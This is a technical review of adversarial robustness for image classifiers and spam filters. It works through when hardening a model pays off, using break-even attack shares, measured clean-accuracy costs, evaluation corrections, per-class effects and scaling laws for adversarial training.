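| Filter | Spam let through (penalty 10) | Legitimate mail blocked (penalty 10) | Average score (penalty 10) | Average score (penalty 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no disguises | 94 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
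| Ordinary, disguised spam | 481 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Adversary-aware, disguised spam | 93 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Using no filter would score 0.67. Against disguised spam, the ordinary filter does slightly worse, since it catches none of it and still blocks two real messages. With a penalty of 1,000, the ordinary filter does worse than no filter even when no spam is disguised, because it blocks one real message.

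The adversary-aware filter does so well because its assumption about the spammer is exactly right. It gives probability zero to any undisguised spam message that the spammer had the means to disguise. In this test the spammer had the means to disguise every message, so by its own formula the filter would let through the 387 undisguised spam messages that the ordinary filter catches. Dalvi and colleagues did not test that case. A defender who optimises for one kind of attacker can do badly against one who makes less effort.

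Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, drop the assumption that each side knows the other's costs. Their defender draws many possible sets of gains and costs for the attacker, works out the attacker's best disguise for each, and uses the share of draws that lead to a given disguise as that disguise's probability. If the attacker would leave a message unchanged in 30% of draws, the defender assigns a 30% probability to receiving it undisguised.

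Later work in this line also assigns a cost to each change an attacker makes. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports the same median evasion cost for a linear phishing detector and a more complex one built from decision trees. The cost depended on the lowest-cost change available. Blocking the lowest-cost changes made evasion impossible in some cases and left its cost unchanged in the rest.

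### The break-even attack share

The same accounting works for the choice between a standard and a hardened model. Adding up the cost of errors on ordinary inputs and on attacked ones gives the average loss per input:

$$\text{expected loss}=(1-\rho)\,c_{\text{ben}}\,(1-a)\;+\;\rho\,c_{\text{att}}\,(1-r).$$

Replacing the standard model with the hardened one raises the loss on ordinary inputs by (1 − ρ)*c*_ben(*a*_S − *a*_H) and lowers the loss on attacked ones by ρ*c*_att(*r*_H − *r*_S). At the break-even share these two amounts are equal:

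$$(1-\rho^*)\,c_{\text{ben}}\,(a_S-a_H)=\rho^*\,c_{\text{att}}\,(r_H-r_S)$$

$$\rho^*=\frac{c_{\text{ben}}(a_S-a_H)}{c_{\text{ben}}(a_S-a_H)+c_{\text{att}}(r_H-r_S)}$$

Hardening lowers expected loss if attackers alter more than this share of inputs and raises it if they alter less. The share depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so the defender doesn't need to estimate either cost in absolute terms.

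The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is close enough to zero to ignore. Hardening therefore loses 5.9 points and gains 75.28. If both kinds of error cost the same, ρ* is 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or 7.3%. In errors per 10,000 inputs:

| Attack share | Standard model | Hardened model |
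|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 640 |
| 1% | 150 | 658 |
| 7.3% | 773 | 773 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 1,006 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2,472 |

The result depends on which standard model the defender would otherwise use. Bunzel also gives a median of 96.0% for standard networks whose design matches that of the hardened ones. Against a 96.0% model, hardening costs only 2.4 points and ρ* falls to 3.1%. A defender who could deploy the 99.5% model should compare with that one, since it is what hardening would replace. The cost ratio matters even more:

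| Clean accuracy of the standard model | Ordinary errors cost ten times as much | Equal costs | Attacked errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 43.9% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 96.0% | 24.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

A spam filter with Dalvi and colleagues' penalties is on the left side of this table, because the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is much larger than the penalty for missing spam. A system that checks faces at a secure door is probably on the right. Replacing the same standard model with the same hardened one can therefore help one defender and hurt the other.

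The formula assumes that all ordinary errors cause the same loss, but hardening can also change which errors a model makes. In the Gaussian example of Dobriban and colleagues, a rare class makes up 20% of inputs. Per 100 ordinary inputs, the most accurate rule makes 11.2 errors and the most robust rule makes 13.7, an increase of 22%. The most accurate rule misses 7.6 of the 20 rare-class inputs, and the most robust rule misses 13.0. If missing a rare input causes five times the loss of a false alarm, hardening raises the loss from ordinary errors by 58%. A defender with unequal classes should therefore add up the losses class by class.

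If the hardened model costs more to run, the defender also pays the difference on every input, attacked or not. In the main example, an extra cost per input equal to 1% of the cost of an error raises the break-even share from 7.3% to 8.5%. The extra cost matters most for defences such as randomised smoothing, which run the network many times for each answer.

### Two published break-even figures

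In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) hardened an ImageNet classifier by adding a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's scores for a picture and for its altered version. Against an attacker with a budget of 16/255 who tried to make the model give one particular wrong label, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy, up from 0.7% with ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell to 72%, a loss they considered worthwhile.

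Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a graph from that work in which the break-even attack share is 7.1%. With a robustness gain of 27.2 points and equal costs, the formula gives this figure if the standard model's clean accuracy was about 74%.

The graph also includes a network that Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures without the penalty. It has higher clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model and higher robust accuracy than the standard one, but it is not the best choice at any attack share. When 7.1% of inputs are attacked, the other two models each classify about 69% of inputs correctly. The mixture-trained network's robust accuracy is 3.9%, so it would need a clean accuracy of about 73.8% to beat them, almost as high as the standard model's.

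Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) generalised the comparison in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*. Their "correct classification rate" is (1 − ρ)*a* + ρ*r*, which is one minus the expected loss when every error costs 1. They advise against defending a classifier if an attacker can alter no more than the break-even share of inputs. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, they put that share at about 17%.

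The published accuracies give a slightly lower number. Adversarial training cost this network 7.9 points of clean accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy depends on the attack:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, hardened | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% | 15.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 0.0% | 64.2% | 11.0% |

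Neither direct attack gives 17%, but a difference of one or two points doesn't affect Samsinger and colleagues' argument. The last row describes an attacker who can't see the defender's model and trains a copy in the same way. This attacker's alterations still fool the standard network on every picture, while the hardened network resists them much better than it resists a direct attack. Hardening therefore becomes worthwhile at a lower attack share, even though the attacker is weaker.

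### How strongly to harden

A defender can also choose among several degrees of hardening. Samsinger and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with four versions hardened by a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. The standard network was best when up to about 10% of inputs were attacks, a mildly hardened one was best between 10% and 30%, and a more strongly hardened one was best above 30%. The other two hardened versions were never best.

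The same calculation works for the ten TRADES networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, where a larger weight means stronger hardening. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 pays if attackers alter more than 13.5% of inputs, but raising it from 4 to 5 pays only above 75%. With equal costs, the best weight changes with the attack share:

| Attack share | Best TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
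|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.5% | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 13.5% to 27% | 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 27% to 34% | 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 34% to 49% | 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 49% to 61% | 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 61% to 75% | 4.0 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| Above 75% | 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The table leaves out the standard network, which is the better choice when the share of attacked inputs is lowest. The most robust of the ten networks is the right choice only if the defender expects attackers to alter three quarters of all inputs. Leaderboards that rank models by robust accuracy alone put that network first.

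Some methods train directly on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on ordinary pictures with a chosen probability and otherwise on pictures altered by various amounts. Doubling the weight on ordinary pictures raised a wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. This change lowers expected error if attackers alter less than about 18% of inputs at 8/255. On a ResNet-18, the same change raised both accuracies, so the best proportion of ordinary pictures in training isn't necessarily the proportion the defender expects to receive.

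### When the measured robustness disappears

A longer attack soon overturned the 7.1% figure for logit pairing. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original tests used at most ten attack steps. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps or until it stopped improving, and robust accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, robust accuracy was 0.1%.

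Logit pairing had made the loss around each picture bumpier, so the attack still succeeded but needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published numbers came from different networks, which they had not released. The new test therefore doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%, but it removes the reason to rely on it.

If the loss of clean accuracy stays at about 2.1 points, the break-even share rises quickly as the gain in robust accuracy shrinks:

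| Gain in robust accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 27.2 points (as first reported) | 7.1% |
| 10 points | 17% |
| 5 points | 29% |
| 1 point | 68% |
| 0.1 points | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

At a gain of zero, the hardened model matches the ordinary one only if attackers alter every input. The re-tested figure of 0.6% is just below the 0.7% that Kannan and colleagues reported for ordinary training, so the gain is negative and there is no break-even share. The gain can be negative even when the defence isn't broken. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes tests in which adversarial training did worse than an undefended baseline in most attack settings.

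Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper limit on the true value. The standard model's is already near zero, so a stronger attack can usually only lower the hardened model's figure, which raises the break-even share. If the best CIFAR-10 model's true robust accuracy were 60% instead of 75.28%, its break-even share against the 99.5% standard model would be 9.0% instead of 7.3%. At 30% it would be 16.4%. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so a defender who uses it for the hardened model, and the result of a strong attack for the standard one, will if anything overestimate the break-even share.

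### Attackers who submit unaltered inputs

The attackers considered so far alter inputs within the budget, but in Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The average number of tries therefore depends only on clean accuracy. It is about 200 for a standard model with 99.5% clean accuracy and about 16 for a hardened model with 93.6%. An attacker limited to ten tries succeeds 5% of the time against the standard model and 48% of the time against the hardened one.

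Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences raise test error and so help this attacker. In the expected-loss formula, the model's accuracy against this attacker equals its clean accuracy, so hardening lowers both by 5.9 points and raises the expected loss at every attack share.

Real attackers may be a mixture. Suppose that a fraction *t* of the malicious inputs are unaltered, and the rest are PGD alterations within the budget. If all errors cost the same, an unaltered input counts the same whoever sent it, so only the altered ones favour hardening. The break-even share then becomes

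$$\rho^*(t)=\frac{\rho^*}{1-t}.$$

For the best CIFAR-10 model, hardening lowers expected loss only if more than 7.3% of inputs are malicious, assuming all the malicious inputs are altered. That threshold rises to 14.5% if half of the malicious inputs are unaltered, and to 73% if nine tenths are. If more than about 93% are unaltered, hardening never lowers expected loss.

Some attackers don't bother with small alterations. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users with presumably no special expertise in machine learning posted pictures that fooled it, including ones of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Other attackers alter their inputs far beyond any budget. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across handwritten digits and fooled the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues in a median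 of six tries, although the digits stayed readable. Changing only the background pixels fooled it every time. Knocking over a stop sign defeats a standard and a hardened sign reader equally, so vandals who do that add nothing to the case for hardening.

These examples show that *r* has to be measured against the attacks a defender will actually face, not that hardening is useless. Goodfellow places most deployments somewhere between "always attacked" and "never attacked", and he objects to treating the benchmark test set as if it represented the conditions of use. He wants defenders to approximate the real mixture of inputs as closely as they can, and gives the graph from Kannan and colleagues as an example of how to choose. His co-authors give similar advice, asking anyone who proposes a defence to state which inputs they expect and how much weight they give to each kind of error.

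### When the attack share is uncertain

Defenders rarely know ρ, but a rough estimate is often enough for a defender who only wants the lowest average loss. Expected loss is linear in ρ, so only the mean of the defender's estimates matters, as long as the attack share doesn't depend on which model they deploy. That condition can fail when attackers respond to the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach to the attacker's choice of action. Its defender maximises expected utility over her own beliefs about what the attacker will do, because assuming that both sides start from the same beliefs is unrealistic in security.

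Suppose a defender estimates a 90% chance that nobody will attack and a 10% chance that attackers will alter 60% of inputs. The mean attack share is 6%, just below the 7.3% break-even share, so the standard model has the lower expected loss. If all errors are equally harmful, the standard model gets 6.5% of inputs wrong on average and the hardened model 7.5%. But if the attack comes, the standard model gets 60% wrong and the hardened one 17%. A business that could tolerate a steady 7% error rate but not a month at 60% has good reason to harden, even though that raises its average loss.

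## How large the accuracy cost is when measured

The break-even attack share depends on the difference in clean accuracy between the standard and hardened models, but papers on hardening usually report only one of the two accuracies. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, one hardened WideResNet-28-10, a common image network with 28 layers, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. A standard network of the same design has 94.78% clean accuracy in that list, the designers' own figure is 96.0%, and the best standard model of any design reaches 99.5%. Compared with these three baselines, hardening lowered clean accuracy by 2.3, 3.6 or 7.1 points. If every error causes the same loss, the corresponding break-even shares are 3.4%, 5.0% and 9.5%.

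### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel built VanillaBench ("vanilla" means standard) to supply the missing comparison. It compares all 186 hardened models on RobustBench's four lists, published from 2018 to 2024, with five baselines. Three are the best accuracy, the median, and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The fourth is the best standard model published by the hardened model's year. The fifth is a standard network of the same architecture, or of a similar one where Bunzel found no published figure for the same one. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

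| Setting | Hardened models | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to best, ten most robust models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

Some of Bunzel's figure captions are inconsistent with these numbers. According to one caption, every hardened CIFAR-10 model has clean accuracy below 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. RobustBench's list is consistent with the tables.

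The averages over all models include some that nobody would deploy. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest gap has only 44.73% clean accuracy because its developers trained it for certified robustness. Four others have robust accuracy below 1.5% under AutoAttack, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The ten most robust models better indicate how much clean accuracy a defender would lose today.

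### Which baseline suits which decision

For a defender, the right baseline is the best standard model that the available hardware can run. Comparing models with the same architecture measures only how much accuracy adversarial training removes from a given network.

The measured accuracy cost can be positive or negative, depending on the baseline. In the list of Croce and colleagues, three hardened ResNet-50s have between 55.62% and 64.02% clean accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.52% for a standard ResNet-50. The most robust network in the list, a much larger transformer, Swin-L, has 78.62%. A defender who still runs a standard ResNet-50 would therefore gain clean accuracy by switching to the hardened Swin-L. But anyone who can run a hardened Swin-L could also run a standard one, so the old ResNet-50 is the wrong baseline.

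The median baseline suits almost no decision because it depends on who submitted results. The ImageNet list on Papers with Code includes accuracies as low as 38.1%, for models that learned from one or a few examples per class, and the CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries. Matching by year changes very little, because the best standard models date from 2020 for CIFAR and 2022 for ImageNet.

### Architectures that only roughly match

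Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for the exact architecture of only 90 models and used a related network's accuracy for another 94. Many of the most robust models use WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel substituted the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, with an accuracy of 95.34%. Even WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, so a standard WideResNet-70-16 would probably be more accurate than the substitute, and the true accuracy gap is probably larger than the measured one.

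The substitution also helps explain why a few hardened networks score above their baseline at ℓ2 0.5. The largest surplus is 0.40 points, from a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy that was also trained on extra images.

On CIFAR-100 the stand-in baseline is wrong in the other direction and is far too high. Bunzel places the most robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, so the baseline must be 95.34%. That is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Bunzel's CIFAR-100 figure for WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%. Nine of the 38 hardened CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16. If Bunzel compared all nine with 95.34%, using 80.75% instead would shrink the average gap across the 38 models from 17.5 points to about 14.0.

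With exact matches alone, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also 14.0 points, though only ten models have an exact match. The drop is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), 4.0 on CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) and 8.5 on ImageNet, close to the figures in the table.

### Extra training data on one side

Hardened and standard networks are often trained on different images. A WideResNet-70-16 hardened on CIFAR-10 alone has 85.29% clean accuracy, 10.1 points below a standard network's 95.34%. A version hardened with extra images has 91.10%, a loss of 4.2 points. The standard network was trained without the extra images, which would presumably have helped it too, so the 4.2-point figure understates the cost of hardening. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, although its top CIFAR-10 model used 300 million of them.

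The best standard models also benefit from extra data. The 91.0% ImageNet baseline belongs to CoCa, which its developers trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel tried to filter out models with extra data, but the best ImageNet accuracy is 91.0% with or without the filter, so the filter evidently missed CoCa. Because part of the gap to the best model comes from more data, the gap is misleading for judging whether robustness itself lowers accuracy. This doesn't matter to a defender choosing between finished models.

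### Attacks that were too weak

Bunzel ranks hardened models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In all four settings, the top model uses MeanSparse, an operator added to an already hardened network to flatten small variations in its features. This flattening can hide the gradients that attacks rely on. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger attack that replaced the operator's gradient with a smooth approximation found more errors. The lists of Croce and colleagues also give lower accuracy under attack for the top models in the other two settings.

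| Setting | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known | Most robust after correction (clean / robust) | Break-even share against best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68% / 73.71% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54% / 84.97% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22% / 42.66% | 33% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62% / 59.68% | 17% |

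MeanSparse loses first place in every setting. In the two ℓ∞ CIFAR settings, the new leader is the same network without the MeanSparse operator, so the apparent improvement was a measurement error. The break-even shares assume that all errors are equally harmful and that the standard model has no robust accuracy. The correction barely changes these shares, but they vary more with the task. On CIFAR-100, attackers would have to alter a third of all inputs before the hardened model had the lower expected loss.

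Corrections can be larger, as when the robust accuracy of another CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work in which TRADES produced misleading gradients under certain training settings, and work in which an attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### Results missing from the lists

As of April 2026, RobustBench's lists had no entry newer than 2024. Progress has continued since then, but mostly by refining one recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes a training framework from 2023 as the state of the art.

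The strongest CIFAR results outside the lists come from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their large transformer beats the corrected leaders on both measures in all three CIFAR settings:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap to best standard model | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
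| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.7 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | −2.5 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.6 | 24% |

Wu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the same transformer with ordinary training, so the accuracy cost for this architecture is unknown. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model, more than 11 points above the best network on RobustBench's list.

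### One budget, one setting, one score

A leaderboard gives robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, but attackers choose their own. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at four budgets for a small network, a PreActResNet-18, and compares ten-step adversarial training with quicker methods. Of these, FreeAT uses each gradient computation both to alter the image and to update the network, and N-FGSM takes one attack step from a noisy starting point.

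| Dataset and method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten steps | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-10, FreeAT | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ten steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |
| CIFAR-100, N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |

At 8/255, N-FGSM looks like a bargain, about one point behind. At 32/255 it has no robustness at all. FreeAT already fails at 16/255.

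Changing the distance measure can reduce robust accuracy as much as raising the budget. Talluri reports that leading models' worst robust accuracy across several kinds of alteration was 23.5 points below their average. Talluri also cites a benchmark of 16 models in which accuracy against the worst of nine attacks was below random guessing.

The accuracy loss also depends on the strength of hardening, as the sweep of TRADES weights showed. Wu and colleagues varied the same weight on a mid-sized transformer. Lowering it from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. Lowering it again to 2 raised clean accuracy by another 0.86 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 points. A developer who published only the result for a weight of 6 would have reported an avoidable accuracy loss.

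Some researchers merge the two accuracies into one score. Wang and colleagues use the plain average, which is a model's expected accuracy if attackers alter exactly half of all inputs and every error costs the same. They also report the harmonic mean, which penalises a low value on either measure. For two CIFAR-10 training methods, these scores disagree:

| Method | Clean | Robust | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
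|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOVR | 81.90% | 49.40% | 65.65 | 61.63 |
| AWP | 81.11% | 50.09% | 65.60 | 61.93 |

SOVR has a lower expected loss than AWP if attackers alter less than about 53% of inputs, and a higher one if they alter more. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies into one score, because any single score hides information.

### Classes that lose far more than the average

An average gap can also hide a very uneven loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the error rates of a standard and a hardened PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures in each class. At 8/255 the standard network got every attacked picture wrong. Treating each class as a separate problem with equal error costs gives very different break-even shares:

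| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, hardened | Robust error, hardened | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 33% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 6.1% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 4.7% |

Hardening lowered clean accuracy on the cat class by 23.5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 17.3 points. A defender who mostly needs to recognise cats is therefore better off with the standard network unless attackers alter more than half of the cat pictures. For cars, hardening becomes worthwhile when attackers alter about one picture in 16.

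Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. The most accurate linear boundary sits closer to the centre of the compact class, which leaves extra room for the spread-out class. The best boundary under attack is the most accurate one for classes whose centres are closer together. It leaves less extra room, so it misclassifies more of the spread-out class. In their simulated example, the centres are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variances are 2 and 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. Hardening raises the clean error of the spread-out class from 1.12% to 1.48% and lowers that of the compact class from 0.76% to 0.50%, so the average error rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

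The researchers saw similar disparities on SVHN, with a wider network, under ℓ2 budgets and with randomised smoothing. Their remedy gives each class its own weights for natural and boundary error during training. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also balances errors according to the class an attack pushes an image toward. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the results of such methods as unsatisfactory. VanillaBench gives no figures by class, so a defender with one critical class has to measure accuracy on that class.

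### The cost in computation

A rough count supports Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that ten-step adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training. An ordinary step takes three units of work per image: one to run forward through the network, one to run back and find how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and about one to compute the weight gradients. Each attack round needs only the first two, so ten rounds take 20 units. TRADES then uses one unit to compute the output on the original image and six to train on both the original and altered versions, for a total of 27 units, or nine times the ordinary three. Mądry and colleagues' simpler method trains only on the altered version, so it takes 23 units, or about 7.7 times the ordinary amount.

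Hardened networks also tend to train for longer. The wide network that Wu and colleagues set out to beat was trained for 2,000 passes through its data, while a common recipe for standard CIFAR-10 networks uses about 200. Since each step also takes nine times the computation, the whole run takes about 90 times as much. Wu and colleagues' best transformer was trained for 10,000 passes at 3.18 steps per second on a large cluster of Google TPUs. If a pass is 50,000 images, the run took about 43 hours.

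Attackers need far less computation than defenders, because they attack only the pictures they want to submit, while defenders have to attack every training picture on each pass. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also concludes from large-scale experiments that attackers have a computational advantage. But defenders do adversarial training only once, and the network then takes no more computation to run than a standard network of the same size.

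## How far data, scale and combined models reduce the cost

A WideResNet-28-10 hardened on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is about 11 percentage points less accurate on clean images than a standard network of the same design. Researchers have narrowed this gap mainly by using more images and computation for adversarial training. Others combine the outputs of a hardened network and a standard one, which requires no further training.

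### Extra training pictures

Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and robust self-training supplies them by using a standard network to label new images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10 with about 500,000 unlabelled images in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

Zekai Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used pictures generated by a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The model learns from the same 50,000 training pictures but can then produce millions of new ones.

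The table shows the effect in three hardened WideResNet-28-10 models. The first row gives Wang and colleagues' results for TRADES training, from their work on Robust Alignment, and the other two rows come from RobustBench. The break-even shares assume equal error costs and a standard network with 96.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share |
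|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.35% | 51.88% | 17% |
| With unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% | 9.6% |
| With generated pictures (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 5.0% |

Both accuracies rose at each step, which no change to the TRADES weight achieves across its whole range. But the 2023 network also trained for much longer, so the images don't account for all of the gain.

The kind of picture matters as well as the number. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10's training pictures by how often networks got them wrong during training, then hardened networks without the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest:

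| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Dropping the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. If all errors are equally harmful, this lowers expected loss only when attackers alter more than about 61% of inputs.

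Lee and colleagues argue that a hardened network memorises the hard pictures instead of learning anything general from them. When they trained on only the 10,000 hardest pictures, ordinary training still reached 77.60% clean accuracy, but adversarial training reached only 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With the 10,000 easiest pictures, adversarial training reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy. They propose keeping the hard pictures but training the network toward less certain labels on them. In tests, this raised robust accuracy about as much as dropping the pictures did, and clean accuracy fell only slightly.

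### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 could improve with more images, better images and larger networks. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven versions of three generators. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and the generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

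They then fitted a formula for the test loss, using *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training pictures:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{u}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{s}}{D^{v}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{t}$$

The loss here is the TRADES objective, and the letters other than *N* and *D* are constants fitted to the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of a given quality. It was about 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

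The formula predicted the loss well for two generators left out of the fit. It fitted poorly once the worst generator was included, and Bartoldson and colleagues built a more complicated formula that could cover all seven. The two formulas led to similar conclusions.

A training run takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the network's size and *D* is the number of training images, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. As the budget grows, both should grow at about the same rate if the images are good, but most of the increase should go into the network if the images are of the worst quality, because adding more of them helps little.

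By this measure, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy, and it takes less than a third of the computation to run. Another network, trained only on generated images and none of the original CIFAR-10 images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy.

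The largest run used 500 million training samples, about 300 million of them distinct, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. By the formula, the 2023 record took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and this run took more than 10²¹. The largest run therefore used roughly five times the computation or more to gain 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 0.6 points of clean accuracy over the efficient smaller network.

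The fitted curve flattens near 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans perform at about the same level. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then on sale. This is a billion times the computation of the largest run, so the estimate extends the curve far beyond any data. It also describes only one family of networks on one dataset. A better architecture or training method would have a different curve, so the researchers recommend looking for those instead of simply scaling up.

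Progress since then fits that advice. In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a large transformer that beat the 2024 record by 2.1 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 points in robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy is still about 15 points below the predicted ceiling.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling is below 100% partly because an attack at 8/255 can change what a small picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong to three members of their team and to GPT-4. The raters chose one of the ten classes for each picture and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then rated the unaltered originals the same way and were right much more often.

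If people would get all the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most of these showed nothing clear, but in 39% the attack had turned something else into a recognisable bird or cat, so the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class.

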